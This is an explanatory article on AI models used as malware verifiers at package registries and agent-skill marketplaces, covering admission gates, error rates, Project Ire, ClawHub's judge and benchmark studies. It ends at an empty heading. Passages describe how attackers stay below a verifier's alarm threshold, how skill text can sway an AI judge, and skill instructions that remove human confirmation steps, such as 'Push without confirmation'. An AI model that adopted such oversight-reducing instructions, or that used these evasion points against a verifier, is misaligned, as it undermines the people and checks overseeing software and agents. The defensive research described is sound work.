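# Using AI models to judge whether unseen software is safe to run

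## What it means to judge software before it runs

Judging software before it runs means examining a program that nobody has yet vouched for and deciding whether a computer may install it. The question comes up most often at registries, which are public services where people download ready-made software and almost anyone can upload more. npm is the main registry for JavaScript packages, and PyPI is the main one for Python. ClawHub offers agent skills, which are bundles of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that tell an AI agent how to do a task. Registries receive far more software than people can read. GitHub, which runs npm, counts more than 30,000 packages published on npm each day, hundreds of them malicious. Registries, marketplaces for agent skills and antivirus companies have therefore begun to use AI models for part of the examination.

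A developer, or a coding agent working for one, who asked PyPI for the newest version of agent-framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents, at 20:45 UTC on 17 November 2026 would have received version 1.26.1. The package had the right name and about 41,000 downloads a week, and its previous version, five days older, was harmless. But according to Benjamin Read's *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (2026), an analysis from the security company Wiz, somebody had uploaded 1.26.1 at 20:35 with a credential stealer inside, which is code that collects passwords and access keys and sends them to an outsider. A second malicious version followed at 21:08, and both were gone from PyPI by about 21:30. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the stealer targeted keys to Microsoft's cloud and to GitHub's build service. Once installed,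 the stealer ran every time Python started, even if nobody used the package, so checking the package after installation would have been too late.

A list of known malware is little help at 20:45, because it holds only software that somebody has already examined and reported, and ten minutes after an upload there is usually no report. In a July 2026 review of its defences, GitHub (2026) described attackers as relying on speed, hoping that many projects will take in a malicious release before anyone notices. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for keeping a project's packages up to date, now waits until a release is three days old before proposing it. That would have been ample for agent-framework. But the wait only works if somebody else examines the release in the meantime, and sometimes that takes much longer. Arghire (2026), in *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads*, described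 eight malicious npm packages from a campaign that began in August 2023. Some releases also cannot wait, because they fix a flaw that attackers are already using, and Dependabot proposes security updates without the delay.

Lists of known malware can also flag safe software. GitHub paused Dependabot's malware alerts in 2022 because companies' private packages set off many false alarms by sharing names with public packages on the list. GitHub's *Dependabot now detects malware in npm dependencies* (2026) announces the return of the alerts, with filters, and warns that some of these false alarms will remain.

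### Gates, verdicts and errors

An admission gate is a check that software must pass before anyone can install or run it. The gate can be at the registry, as in the scheme that GitHub announced in *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026), or closer to the user. GitHub's package firewall, which entered public preview in October (GitHub, 2026), sits between the registry and a company's build machines or coding agents. It checks each requested package against the company's rules, such as a minimum age and no malware reports, and users can request an exception if it blocks a package by mistake.

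Rules of that kind don't require judging the code. For software that is on no list, the gate needs a verifier, the system that examines the software and gives a verdict such as safe, suspicious or malicious. The verdict applies to an artefact, the exact file or bundle of files that somebody submitted, which may differ from the public source code. Read found that the main branch of agent-framework's public source code did not contain the stealer, which suggests that the attacker built the release elsewhere and uploaded it directly. A verifier that examined the public source code instead of the uploaded file would have missed the stealer.

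A verifier can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. The table uses invented numbers for 1,000 artefacts, of which 100 are malicious. A verdict of "suspicious" counts as a flag.

| | Verifier flags it | Verifier passes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Malicious (100)** | Correct detection: 90 | False accept: 10 |
| **Harmless (900)** | False reject: 18 | Correct acceptance: 882 |

A false accept is malicious software that the verifier lets through, and a false reject is harmless software that it blocks or flags. Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of malicious software that the verifier flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The miss rate is the remaining 10%. The false reject rate is the share of harmless software that the verifier blocks or flags, here 18 of 900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged software that is malicious, here 90 of 108, or about 83%.

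The base rate is the share of all submitted software that is malicious. The table uses 10%, which is far higher than a registry is likely to see. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) reports about 73 harmless packages on PyPI for every malicious one, a base rate of roughly 1.4%. This figure is rough because it includes only malicious packages on record, which leaves out malware that nobody has caught, and because it counts packages, whereas a gate would count submissions. Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the verifier's skill.

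### Reading the code and running it

Static analysis examines an artefact without running it. The simplest form searches for text found in earlier malware. More thorough methods trace whether data from a password file could reach a command that sends it over the network, or compare the uploaded artefact with the project's public source. Some of the best evidence is outside the code. For example, version 1.26.1 of agent-framework had no matching release in Microsoft's repository. It was published in one file format instead of the project's usual two, and without the companion package that usually comes out with it. These signs don't prove malice, since a tired maintainer could produce the same pattern, but they could all be found before anyone ran the software.

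Dynamic analysis runs the software in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no lasting harm, and records which files it opens and which addresses it contacts. This helps when code is scrambled and hard to read, because the sandbox records what the code does when it runs. But it records only one run, under one set of conditions, for a limited time. Static analysis covers the parts of the code that rarely run, but it has to work out what they would do, and it cannot cover instructions that the program would fetch from elsewhere later.

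The time available often determines whether software is run in a sandbox or analyzed statically. OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* argues that npm's typical delay of five minutes rules out a long sandbox run and leaves fast static analysis. This inference is plausible, but npm's announcement did not describe the scanner.

Both methods yield evidence about what a program does or could do, but whether it should do it is a separate question. In *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), an early theoretical treatment, Cohen divided detection into "by appearance" and "by behavior" and saw that the latter faces this problem, because a virus requests the same services from the computer as legitimate programs do. Backup software, for example, reads every file on a machine and sends copies to a distant server, and a program that steals data does the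 same.

### Three meanings of "safe"

People who ask whether a package is safe may want to know whether it is malicious, whether it has flaws an attacker could exploit, or whether it is acceptable for a particular user and purpose. A package can be safe in one of these senses but not in another.

Malicious software is harmful by design, whereas a flaw is a mistake. Ryan and colleagues call a package malicious when an adversary has deliberately put harmful functions into it, to expose a system's data, tamper with the system or disable it. A library written in good faith may still contain an error that lets an outsider take over the machine. GitHub keeps malware alerts separate from vulnerability alerts, which makes sense because the remedies differ. Users of a flawed package install the corrected version, but users of a malicious one have to remove it and assume that strangers now have the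 machine's passwords.

Whether a program is acceptable depends on facts that can't be found in the program itself. Penetration testers break into systems with the owners' permission to find weak points, and their tools belong on a tester's laptop but not on a hospital's reception computer. npm's dual-use policy (2026) permits legitimate software of this sort, whose abilities can resemble malware to an automated scanner. The policy asks maintainers to declare such software and describe its intended use, but still bans actual malware whatever the declaration says. Evans gives a more everyday example in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*. A program that replaces the advertisements in web pages may be malware, an ad blocker doing what the machine's owner wants, or a trade-off the user has knowingly accepted.

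From here on, "safe" means "not malicious", which is mainly what AI verifiers at registries try to determine. A package that is safe in this sense may still have many security vulnerabilities or be unsuitable for the person installing it.

### Why no verifier can be right about every program

Suppose that the definitions were settled and the verifier had unlimited time. It still could not be right about everything. Cohen proved this in the 1980s for viruses, programs that copy themselves into other programs when they run, and the proof later appeared in a journal as part of Cohen's *Computer Viruses* (1987). It works by contradiction:

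1. Assume that a perfect detector exists. It takes the text of any program, always finishes, and outputs "virus" exactly when that program would infect others.
2. Write a new program that contains the detector and begins by running it on the new program's own text.
3. If the detector outputs "virus", the new program stops and infects nothing. It is therefore not a virus, and the detector was wrong.
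4. If the detector outputs "not a virus", the new program goes on to infect others. It is therefore a virus, and the detector was wrong again.
5. The detector has no other output available, so it is wrong about this program in every case. The perfect detector of step 1 cannot exist.

Evans gives a proof that does not rely on a program built around the detector it defeats. It starts from Alan Turing's result of the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually finish or run forever. Evans attaches to an arbitrary program an infection that starts only when the program finishes. The combination behaves like a virus if and only if the original program finishes. (The original might itself infect files, so Evans redirects everything it writes to a temporary copy, which then disappears.) A perfect virus detector could therefore determine, for every program, whether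 it finishes, which Turing showed to be impossible.

The same argument works if "infects other programs" is replaced with "deletes the user's files". Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, is the general form. If a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no program can decide correctly in every case whether a given program has it. The theorem applies to "sends the contents of a password file to an outside address", provided that network traffic counts as part of what the program computes. It doesn't apply to properties of the program's text. Lecture slides from Brown University give the example of whether an abstract machine has exactly three internal states, which anyone can check by counting.

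The word "malicious" refers to somebody's purpose, so it is not yet a property of this kind. The theorem applies only once someone replaces the word with an exact description of behaviour, and exact descriptions tend to include programs they shouldn't. By Cohen's own definition, a compiler (a program that turns source code into runnable code) is a virus when it compiles a new version of itself, so a perfect virus detector, if one could exist, would flag it.

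### What the theorems leave open

An AI model is a program, so these results apply to it however capable it becomes. They rule out a verifier that always finishes and is right about every possible program. They do not imply any particular error rate on the programs that people actually upload. A verifier could be right about every package submitted to PyPI this year without contradicting Cohen, Turing or Rice.

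They also do not force a gate to let malicious software in. A gate that rejects everything has no false accepts, and a more practical gate can reject whatever its verifier cannot settle. The Brown slides describe an analysis that outputs either "definitely halts" or "might halt". Its "definitely halts" answers can always be right as long as it may answer "might halt" when it is unsure. A gate could similarly admit only packages that definitely make no network connections, which is easy to establish for a small package that does arithmetic and calls nothing outside itself. *Rice's Theorem Meets Program Analysis* (2007), a set of lecture slides from Wellesley College, calls this approach conservative approximation. It also names a second approach, restricted systems, in which programmers give up some of what a general-purpose language can do so that questions about their programs become answerable.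 A publisher might also supply a machine-checkable proof that the package has some property, so that the gate only has to check the proof. These approaches burden honest authors, because many useful packages need the network and a strict gate will reject harmless software that it cannot clear.

Evans points out that the proofs assume unlimited memory, which no physical machine has. With finite memory, one could in principle determine whether a program ever stops by running it until it either finished or returned to an earlier state. But the number of possible states is astronomically large, so this would take too long for any gate to use.

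Cohen concluded that, because precise detection is impossible, a defender might accept many false alarms and some missed viruses in order to catch a large number of viruses. How worthwhile this is depends on the error rates, which have to be measured. He also saw that these rates might not last. Although each virus can be detected by some scheme, every scheme can be evaded by some virus, and an attacker who knows the alarm threshold can stay below it. A miss rate measured on last year's malware may therefore understate the miss rate for malware written by people who have had time to study the verifier.

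## How an AI model reaches a verdict on unknown software

The security company Trail of Bits has published a small, deliberately malicious agent skill called csv-summarizer. Its stated purpose is to summarise a spreadsheet file, but it also prints every environment variable, the settings in which developers often keep passwords and access keys. OpenClaw, the project behind ClawHub, uses the skill as an example in the documentation for *ClawScan* (2026), a tool that runs several scanners on the same skill. Cisco's scanner rated csv-summarizer safe. NVIDIA's scanner, SkillSpector, advised caution and flagged one problem in the skill's instructions and another in its script. Both scanners had the same files, so they must have extracted different information or interpreted it differently.

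### From upload to decision

A gate usually begins by computing a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. If the gate has already judged a file with that fingerprint, it can reuse the verdict. When OpenClaw added AI scanning to ClawHub in February 2026, the gate requested a new analysis only if it found no earlier AI verdict. Reusing verdicts saves time and money, but it also repeats any mistakes in them. Repeat scans can correct some of these mistakes, and ClawHub began to re-scan every active skill daily.

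The evidence builder, an ordinary program, then unpacks the artefact and extracts what the model will see. Any file it cannot open goes unanalysed, unless the gate refuses such files altogether. ClawHub refuses compiled Python files because one of its scanners cannot yet inspect them, according to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*. As a result, some honest authors will have to repackage their skills.

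Extraction is easy for csv-summarizer, whose instructions and script are readable text. A compiled program is harder, because compilation discards most of the names and structure in the source code. A decompiler reconstructs something like the original, but it has to guess. *Multi-View Decompilation for LLM-Based Malware Classification* (Efe and Raina, 2026) tested five language models on 50 harmless and 50 malicious programs, each compiled and then put through two decompilers, Ghidra and RetDec. GPT-5.4-mini had an F1 score of 71.8% on Ghidra's output, 61.1% on RetDec's and 79.5% when given both. F1 combines precision P and sensitivity S as 2PS/(P + S). Four of the five models did best with both outputs, mainly because they missed less malware. Part of the gain may come from the prompt, which told the models to answer "malicious" if either version was convincing. Still, the gap between the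 two decompilers is evidence that some misses originate in decompilation. The loss is probably greater for scrambled or compressed malware, which *LLM4CodeRE* (2026) describes as a common weakness of older analysis methods too.

The evidence may also be too long for the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues, in *From single pull requests to full software packages*, describe how the monitoring company Datadog dealt with this in its own verifier, BewAIre. They tried several methods on a collection of known malicious packages and counted technical failures as errors:

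- Giving the model the whole package, and falling back on a cheaper model's verdict when it did not fit, was right 94.1% of the time.
- Splitting a large package into pieces, and calling it malicious if any piece was, reached 94.9%.
- Giving the model a map of the package, with file names, sizes and the locations of functions, and letting it open files as needed, reached 95.2%.

A gap of about one percentage point is small, and the stronger reasons for choosing the map were that it ended the technical failures and cut costs. Splitting may separate two pieces of code that are harmful only together, and a model with a map misses whatever it does not open. The comparison could not measure false rejects because every package in it was malicious.

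Once the model has its evidence, it must work out what the software does and whether software of this kind should do it. The second part is simple for csv-summarizer, because summarising a spreadsheet doesn't require a machine's passwords. ClawHub's audits similarly check whether every skill's name, description and requested access match its contents.

Models can fail to understand what a compiled program does. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from the Claude and GPT-5 families on 88 puzzles in which an agent has to analyse a program to recover hidden text. It scored progress through eight stages, from identifying the file type to producing the answer. On hard puzzles, the agents typically recovered the program's structure but stalled when they had to understand its logic. Few of these attempts succeeded with more time or reasoning effort. Judging a program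 malicious often requires less understanding than solving a puzzle, because one clearly harmful function can be enough evidence. Judging it safe is more like solving the puzzle, since the harmful part could be in the code that the model failed to understand.

The model then gives its verdict, sometimes with a level of confidence. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) released a dataset of 67,453 ClawHub skills, in which the verifier reported high confidence in 87.1% of its verdicts, medium in 12.5% and low in 0.4%. The model assigns these labels itself, and the dataset has no human labels to check them against, so a gate shouldn't treat "high" as a probability. Repeated runs can also disagree. When Efe and Raina ran each model five times on the same evidence, the F1 scores varied with a standard deviation of up to 3.3 percentage points.

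Finally, a rule turns the verdict into a decision to admit, hold or block the software. Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* describes a simple rule for companies that use Claude. Claude examines each uploaded third-party skill and returns pass, warn or fail, usually within two minutes. A pass installs the skill, a warning puts it behind a caution banner, and a fail blocks it unless an administrator allows that version. The model's reasons for doubt have no effect if users click past the banner.

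A gate also needs a rule for when there is no verdict. ClawHub has separate statuses for pending and failed audits. It also requires a receipt that identifies the files the model inspected, and rejects the result if the receipt is missing or inconsistent. This guards against verdicts on files the model never opened, although the model can still misunderstand a file it did open.

### Classifiers, single readings and agents

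Antivirus companies used machine learning long before they had language models. They usually trained a classifier on file features, which are measurable properties such as a file's size, the system functions it calls and how random its bytes look. A training program adjusts the weight of each feature until the weighted total separates malicious from harmless files as well as it can on a large labelled collection. The classifier then scores each new file, and the gate flags any file that scores above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false rejects but increases false accepts. Such classifiers are fast and need little computing power, but you can't tell from the score what a program does, and new malware may not resemble anything in the training collection.

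A language model that reads the extracted evidence once can explain its verdict and compare what the software does with its author's stated purpose. Efe and Raina's models worked this way, as did ClawHub's February 2026 gate, which relied on Code Insight, a tool based on Google's Gemini. The operator doesn't have to train the model on malware first, but the model has to judge from the evidence the builder chose and cannot retrieve a crucial file that is missing.

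An agent can gather evidence as it goes. It runs a tool, reads the result and decides what to examine next, until it has enough evidence for a verdict or exhausts its budget. This takes longer and costs more, and the agent may still examine the wrong parts of the software. It is also still affected by the information lost in decompilation, because agents do their static analysis on decompiled code, according to the survey *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026). But if one decompiler's output is unclear, the agent can try another.

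### Project Ire

Microsoft announced Project Ire, a prototype agent for judging compiled software, in August 2025. Its input is a file without metadata, usage data or earlier labels, according to Microsoft's *Project Ire*, so it has no reputation or previous verdict to lean on. The announcement, Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* (2025), describes the following process:

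1. Automated tools identify the file's type and structure and pick out areas of interest.
2. Analysis programs, including angr and Ghidra, reconstruct the control flow graph, a map of which parts of the program can run after which others.
3. A language model works through the key functions and summarises each one. It can call several decompilers, sandboxes that analyse the computer's memory, and a search of technical documentation.
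4. Each result goes into a "chain of evidence", a log that connects the system's claims to what it observed.
5. The system can call a validator, which checks the claims in its report against this log and draws on statements from Microsoft's malware experts.
6. The system completes the report and classifies the file as malicious or benign.

One of Microsoft's examples is a program that disables antivirus software. Ire found a function that lists the running programs and stops those with the names of security products, and it correctly called the file malicious. It also misidentified another function as a defence against debugging, but the validator flagged that claim as unsupported. Microsoft later fixed the problem by updating the decompiler's rules, which suggests the error began in the evidence builder.

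A reviewer can also use the log to trace a claim in the report to the function behind it. This helps more with false rejects than with false accepts. If Ire wrongly flags a program as malware, the reviewer has a specific claim to check, but if it misses malware, the log may contain nothing that looks wrong.

Microsoft has published two tests. The first used public Windows drivers, the programs that let Windows control hardware. The malicious ones came from a database of drivers that attackers use to get around security controls, and the harmless ones came from Windows Update. The second used nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's other automated systems could not classify and were waiting for expert review. All these files were newer than the language models' training data.

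| | Public Windows drivers | Files other systems could not classify |
|---|---|---|
| **Precision** | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| **Sensitivity** | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| **False reject rate** | 2% | 4% |

In the second test, Ire missed about three quarters of the malware. The test included only files that the other systems could not handle, so this figure is not Ire's miss rate for malware in general. Any malware it caught was a gain over those systems, and few of the files it flagged as malware were harmless.

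The safety of an admission gate also depends on how many malicious files the verifier passes. Microsoft doesn't state how many of the test files were malicious, but the share can be estimated from the published rates. If b is the malicious share, the odds b/(1 − b) equal precision/(1 − precision) multiplied by the false reject rate and divided by sensitivity. For the second test this is (0.89/0.11) × (0.04/0.26), or about 1.24, so roughly 55% of the files were malicious. Out of 4,000 such files, Ire would flag about 580 malicious and 70 harmless ones, and pass about 1,640 malicious and 1,710 harmless ones. About 89% of the files it flagged would be malicious, but so would nearly half of the files it passed, which is only slightly below the 55% share among all the files. The same calculation gives a malicious share of about 54% for the drivers, so both precision figures would be lower at a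 registry where malware is rare, if the other rates stayed the same.

The reference labels may also contain errors. Microsoft points out that no program can definitively check a malware verdict, so expert review is the standard. Mike Walker, a research manager at Microsoft, told Help Net Security that in several cases Project Ire had contradicted a human expert and been right.

Ire has also produced a detection strong enough to justify automatically blocking a malware sample from an advanced persistent threat, a skilled and patient group of attackers. Microsoft calls this a conviction case and says Ire was the first reverse engineer at the company, human or machine, to produce one for that sample. The project page still lists the driver results from 2025. According to the page, Ire "will ship" inside Microsoft Defender as Binary Analyzer. Microsoft appears to have published no test results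 in 2026.

### ClawHub's judge

Ire doesn't use other tools' verdicts, whereas ClawHub's verifier starts with several. OpenClaw replaced the single reading of February 2026 with a pipeline called ClawScan, in which a language model judges the findings of other scanners. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, describe the pipeline as it stood at the end of May.

A publisher uploads a skill or links to its source, and three scanners examine it before it enters the catalogue. One is ClawHub's own static analysis. Another, VirusTotal, collects verdicts from about 70 antivirus engines and checks the reputation of web addresses. The third, SkillSpector, which partly relies on a language model, looks for risks such as hidden instructions, excessive permissions and mismatches between a skill's stated purpose and its contents. An AI model, almost always OpenAI's GPT-5.5,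 then receives the three reports along with the skill's origin, metadata and moderation history, and can inspect the skill itself. It judges the skill clean, suspicious or malicious, and the registry publishes a card that describes the skill and the findings.

The scanners rarely flag the same skills, so the judge can't simply go by how many of them flag a skill. Of the skills it judged clean, 32.7% had a SkillSpector warning. It also judged 50 skills malicious that no scanner had flagged, out of 206 malicious verdicts in total, based on their origin, metadata and moderation history. The judge therefore does more than repeat the scanners' reports, but these figures don't show that it is right when it disagrees with them.

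*AI-Assisted Malware Analysis Tips* (Zeltser, 2026) advises analysts to hide earlier reports from an AI agent because it may reuse their conclusions. Ire is designed this way, but it also ignores evidence such as a publisher's history, which can matter more than the code. The skill's own text can also sway the model's verdict.

Of the 67,453 skills, the judge classified 61.9% as clean, 37.8% as suspicious and 0.3% as malicious. Blocking every suspicious skill would shut out more than a third of the registry. Koc and colleagues treat "suspicious" as advice to review a skill before trusting it, and the label can apply to legitimate software, such as a skill for controlling a Roku television device that comes from a known OpenClaw maintainer but didn't properly disclose some of the ways it accepts commands. "Malicious" also covers more than harm to the person who installs the skill. For example,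 the judge gave that verdict to a browser-automation skill that openly promoted ways around websites' bot detection.

ClawHub may hide or quarantine a skill after a severe finding. ClawHub's *Moderation and Account Safety* explains how publishers can download the scan results, fix the problem and submit a new version. Honest publishers need the results to correct a false reject, but dishonest ones can also use them to learn what the scanners detected.

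The pipeline has changed since May. An earlier version of OpenClaw's *Security Audits* listed VirusTotal and A.I.G, a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent that gives the judge further evidence, as parts of an audit. The version available in November no longer listed VirusTotal. This could matter a great deal, because VirusTotal had flagged 72.8% of the skills that the judge called malicious in the May data. Error rates measured on the May pipeline might not hold for the newer one.

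### A cheap filter before an expensive model

Having an agent investigate every upload is expensive, and most uploads are harmless, so some operators screen uploads with a cheaper model and send only the ones it flags to a stronger model. Datadog and the defence company Helsing have described such systems, and the figures below are the companies' own.

Datadog's filter classifies each change to a piece of software as "suspicious" or "benign". Only suspicious changes go on to an agent, which can read further files, look up the author's history and check whether somebody has quietly reversed an earlier change. In Datadog's test on 690 proposed code changes, adding the agent raised accuracy from 97.4% to 99.86% and cut false rejects from 17 to 0.

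These percentages correspond to 18 errors before and one after. If 17 of the first 18 were false rejects, then the other was a false accept, as was the one remaining error, and the agent removed all the false rejects without reducing the number of false accepts. It could not have reduced them, because it only examines software that the filter flags. The sensitivity of the whole system is the filter's sensitivity multiplied by the agent's sensitivity on the malware that reaches it. If the filter catches 95% of malware and the agent confirms 98% of that, the system catches about 93%, less than the filter would catch alone. The false reject rates multiply in the same way, so the system wrongly rejects less safe software than the filter would alone.

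The filter must therefore have a low threshold for flagging a change as suspicious. Doutre and colleagues found that their filter sometimes accepted web addresses that only resembled Datadog's, because it had no tools for looking them up. They added an ordinary program that compares every address with a list of known lookalikes before the model reads the change.

For whole packages, Datadog reports that the system detected 95.5% of confirmed malicious ones. It calls the false reject rate low but doesn't state it. It estimates that a median package of 5,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, costs about 2.5 cents to judge, and one of 87,000 tokens costs 7.2 cents. Both estimates assume that only 5% of packages reach the agent. The system flagged a malicious release of the npm package node-ipc within five minutes of publication. Datadog's researchers, who check such verdicts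 by hand, had alerted customers within 50 minutes.

Helsing's *AI-assisted vetting of software packages* describes a longer process with three stages. The first uses an older approach, a trained classifier, to filter packages. Helsing built it by training DistilBERT, a small language model, on malware samples. Packages it flags go to a large model such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. If that model also considers a package malicious, a security engineer makes the final decision, helped by an agent that researches the package's popularity, maintenance and background. Helsing found that smaller open models raised too many false alarms at the second stage. It tunes both models for high sensitivity and relies on the engineer to clear harmless packages, but it gives no error rates.

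Helsing also proposes training the filter on the decisions of the large model and the engineers. This should reduce false alarms, but it will do less to reduce misses, because the large model and the engineers never see the malware that the filter passes.

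## How accurate AI verdicts have been when measured

Helsing publishes no error rates for its verifier, and the rates that Microsoft and Datadog publish come from their own tests. Academic researchers have begun to measure error rates independently. They use software with reference labels, the answers that a test takes as correct, and count how often the verdicts differ from the labels. Their results range from no missed malware to a scanner that flagged two thirds of the harmless skills in the test. The tests differ at least as much as the verifiers do, so an error rate means little without details of the sample and labels used.

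### Packages and updates

The lowest error rates come from updates to npm packages. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Detection of Malicious Package Updates in npm*, a paper for the 2025 RAID security conference, Wyss, Tassio and colleagues showed three models only the code that had changed since a package's previous version, which cut the text the models had to read by about 95%. The malicious samples were 46 updates from past attacks and 163 copies of well-known packages with malware added. For harmless samples, the researchers used the latest updates of 1,000 packages that many others depend on and 1,000 packages picked at random. They assumed these updates were harmless because most updates are and no official advisory listed them as malware.

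| Model | Malicious samples flagged (of 209) | Harmless updates flagged (of 2,000) |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 209 | 8 |
| **GPT-4-Turbo** | 209 | 16 |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 209 | 75 |

RogueOne, an earlier tool that traces how data moves through code without using a language model, did worse. It flagged 39 of the 46 past attacks and wrongly flagged 124 of the 1,840 harmless updates it managed to analyse.

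The 209 detections are less impressive than they look, because the test contained no varied set of attacks that was new to the whole system. All 163 copies appear to belong to one campaign and run similar cryptocurrency-mining scripts, so a model that recognised one would probably recognise the rest. The 46 past attacks are more varied, but Wyss and colleagues used the language models' answers about all of them to train a small classifier, which turned each prose answer into a verdict. This overlap probably made little difference, because the classifier learned only how to interpret the answers.

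The false reject rates have better support, because Wyss and colleagues also ran GPT-4o on live updates to popular packages from October 2024 to January 2025. It examined 7,661 updates and flagged seven. Three were false alarms, including two versions of a package whose author had scrambled the code that checks for a paid licence. The other four were versions of a social media video downloader whose code was entirely scrambled. Wyss and colleagues found nothing explicitly malicious in it but thought it deserved an analyst's attention. Seven flags in almost three months is a manageable workload. The trial could not measure misses, because nobody had reference labels for the other 7,654 updates.

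Ryan and colleagues found many more false rejects when models judged code from PyPI packages without a previous version to compare it to. They collected 4,070 packages, 370 malicious and 3,700 harmless. Testing every model on all of them would have cost too much, so they tested verdicts on one file from each of 103 packages, 10 malicious and 93 harmless. The 13 models were GPT-4.1, from April 2025, and 12 open models with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters. They tested each model with several combinations of prompt and temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is.

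Average F1 scores ranged from 0.40 for the weakest model to 0.99 for GPT-4.1. The models rarely missed much malware, with sensitivity below 50% in only 1.6% of the combinations, but precision was below 50% in 51% of them. Average F1 fell from 0.74 without worked examples in the prompt to 0.23 with a few. Flagging all 103 files would have scored about 0.18, so with examples most models were hardly more useful than a rule that rejects everything. Qwen-3 Coder's F1 went from 0.00 to 1.00 under the same type of prompt when only the temperature changed. Only ten of the files were malicious, so a single miss lowers sensitivity by ten percentage points, and small differences between models mean little.

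Stronger models have appeared since both studies. The newest proprietary model in either study was GPT-4.1, while ClawHub's judge was running on GPT-5.5 by May 2026.

### Calling it malicious and saying why

Ryan and colleagues also asked the models what made each package malicious. This test used all 370 malicious packages and a list of 47 indicators, such as code that runs during installation or sends data to an outsider. People had already marked which lines of each package contained which indicators. The models found 41% of the marked indicators, and 70% of those they named were correct. Both figures are weighted towards common indicators. The models did better with seven broad categories of behaviour, finding 63%.

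A package often contained eight or nine indicators. Finding one is enough for a correct verdict, but a full explanation has to name them all. Of 50,892 usable responses, 92% named at least one correct indicator and only 135 named exactly the right set.

Many of the missed indicators depend on facts outside the code. For example, some malicious packages add a word to the name of a popular package to attract its users, and the models missed 97% of these cases. Recognising the trick requires knowing which packages are popular. The models also reported indicators that weren't there, often because malware uses some of the same code as ordinary software. For example, a model could report that a package was delivering malware when its script downloaded a safe program.

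A correct verdict can come with a wrong explanation. This is a risk for gates that send flagged software to a human reviewer. If the reviewer finds that the model's explanation is wrong and releases the package, the gate lets malware through even though the model detected it. But the labels were sometimes wrong too. In one package, the label pointed to an attack that the author had disabled by turning it into a comment, while the model had found a command that would run.

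### Agent skills

The results for agent skills vary even more. *SkillVetBench* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model that reads a skill's instructions and code without running them, and reports that the model made no errors on 78 malicious and 22 harmless skills. VirusTotal detected 33% of the same malicious skills, and ClawScan detected 48%.

Other figures in the paper don't fit a perfect score. One table gives the judge's precision as 96%, which would mean about three false rejects alongside the 78 correct detections. In another, which compares four models as judges, detection rates range from 35% for Mixtral-8x7B to 95% for Qwen2.5-32B, so none matches the headline result. The sample is also small. By the paper's own calculation, a verifier that makes no errors on 22 harmless skills could still wrongly reject about 15% of harmless skills in general. All four judges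 are open models from 2023 and 2024, and far stronger models are now available.

*The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, November 2026) found much higher false reject rates with a scanner that people use. The study tested Cisco's scanner, which had rated csv-summarizer safe, on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. The scanner can work from rules alone or add a language model. The researchers added Qwen3:8B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer. They also built their own system, in which a much larger model, Qwen3.5 122B, gives the verdict, and tested it with different kinds of evidence.

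| Verifier | Malicious skills flagged (of 80) | Harmless skills flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| **Cisco's scanner, rules only** | 73 | 33 |
| **Cisco's scanner with Qwen3:8B** | 68 | 40 |
| **Their own system, skill's contents only** | 54 | 21 |
| **The same, with static analysis** | 28 | 3 |
| **The same, with a sandbox run** | 63 | 5 |
| **The same, with both** | 68 | 5 |

Adding the small model to Cisco's scanner made both kinds of error more common, but the scanner might perform differently with a stronger model. The other system's advantage may not come from its design, since that system also had a larger model and more evidence.

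The last four rows are easier to compare, because the same models did the reasoning in all of them. Evidence from the sandbox helped most. But Claude Opus 4.8 operated each skill in the sandbox, with instructions to skip dangerous steps and record why. Part of the improvement may therefore come from a strong model's judgment about which steps were dangerous, not only from what the software did when it ran.

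In one of the five remaining false rejects, the verifier had adequate evidence but still reached the wrong verdict. A skill called research-lookup included instructions to install a vendor's tool by downloading a script and immediately running it. The skill also sent an access key to the service the key was for. The system's report described the installation command as a harmless setup step and noted that the sandbox score was below the threshold for malware, but elsewhere it listed the same command as an attack. The final verdict was malicious, with a score of 92 out of 100.

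Scanners can also flag a safeguard as a threat. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (Sanko and Tian, October 2026) examines instructions that reduce human control over an agent, such as telling it to publish a release without asking. The wording alone is not enough to identify them. As a workflow step, "Push without confirmation" removes a safeguard, but under the heading "Never" it requires the agent to get confirmation before pushing.

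Sanko and Tian tested Cisco's scanner and NVIDIA's SkillSpector on 400 short passages, such as sentences and lines of code, taken from skills. One of the researchers and Claude Opus 5.5 labelled each passage independently, and the researcher settled any disagreements. Of the 400 passages, 61 were labelled as reducing oversight. Depending on the scanner and its settings, 13% to 29% of the flags were on instructions that protect oversight. For example, one SkillSpector rule flagged text that told the agent not to approve things automatically.

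With GPT-5.4 switched on, SkillSpector caught 46% of the 61 passages with a precision of 27%, and Cisco's scanner caught 15% with a precision of 39%. Sanko and Tian then gave GPT-5.4 their own definitions and asked it directly about oversight, and it caught 61% with a precision of 71%. They conclude that the scanners are limited by the question they ask the model, not by the model. The result supports this, but Sanko and Tian changed more than the question. Their prompt included the definitions behind the reference labels, and GPT-5.4 judged individual passages, whereas the scanners read whole files.

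Most of the 61 passages are probably conveniences added in good faith, so these are not error rates for malware. Because the scanners were designed to find attacks, missing such a passage may be reasonable, but treating a safeguard as a risk is harder to defend.

### ClawHub's scanners and human judgement

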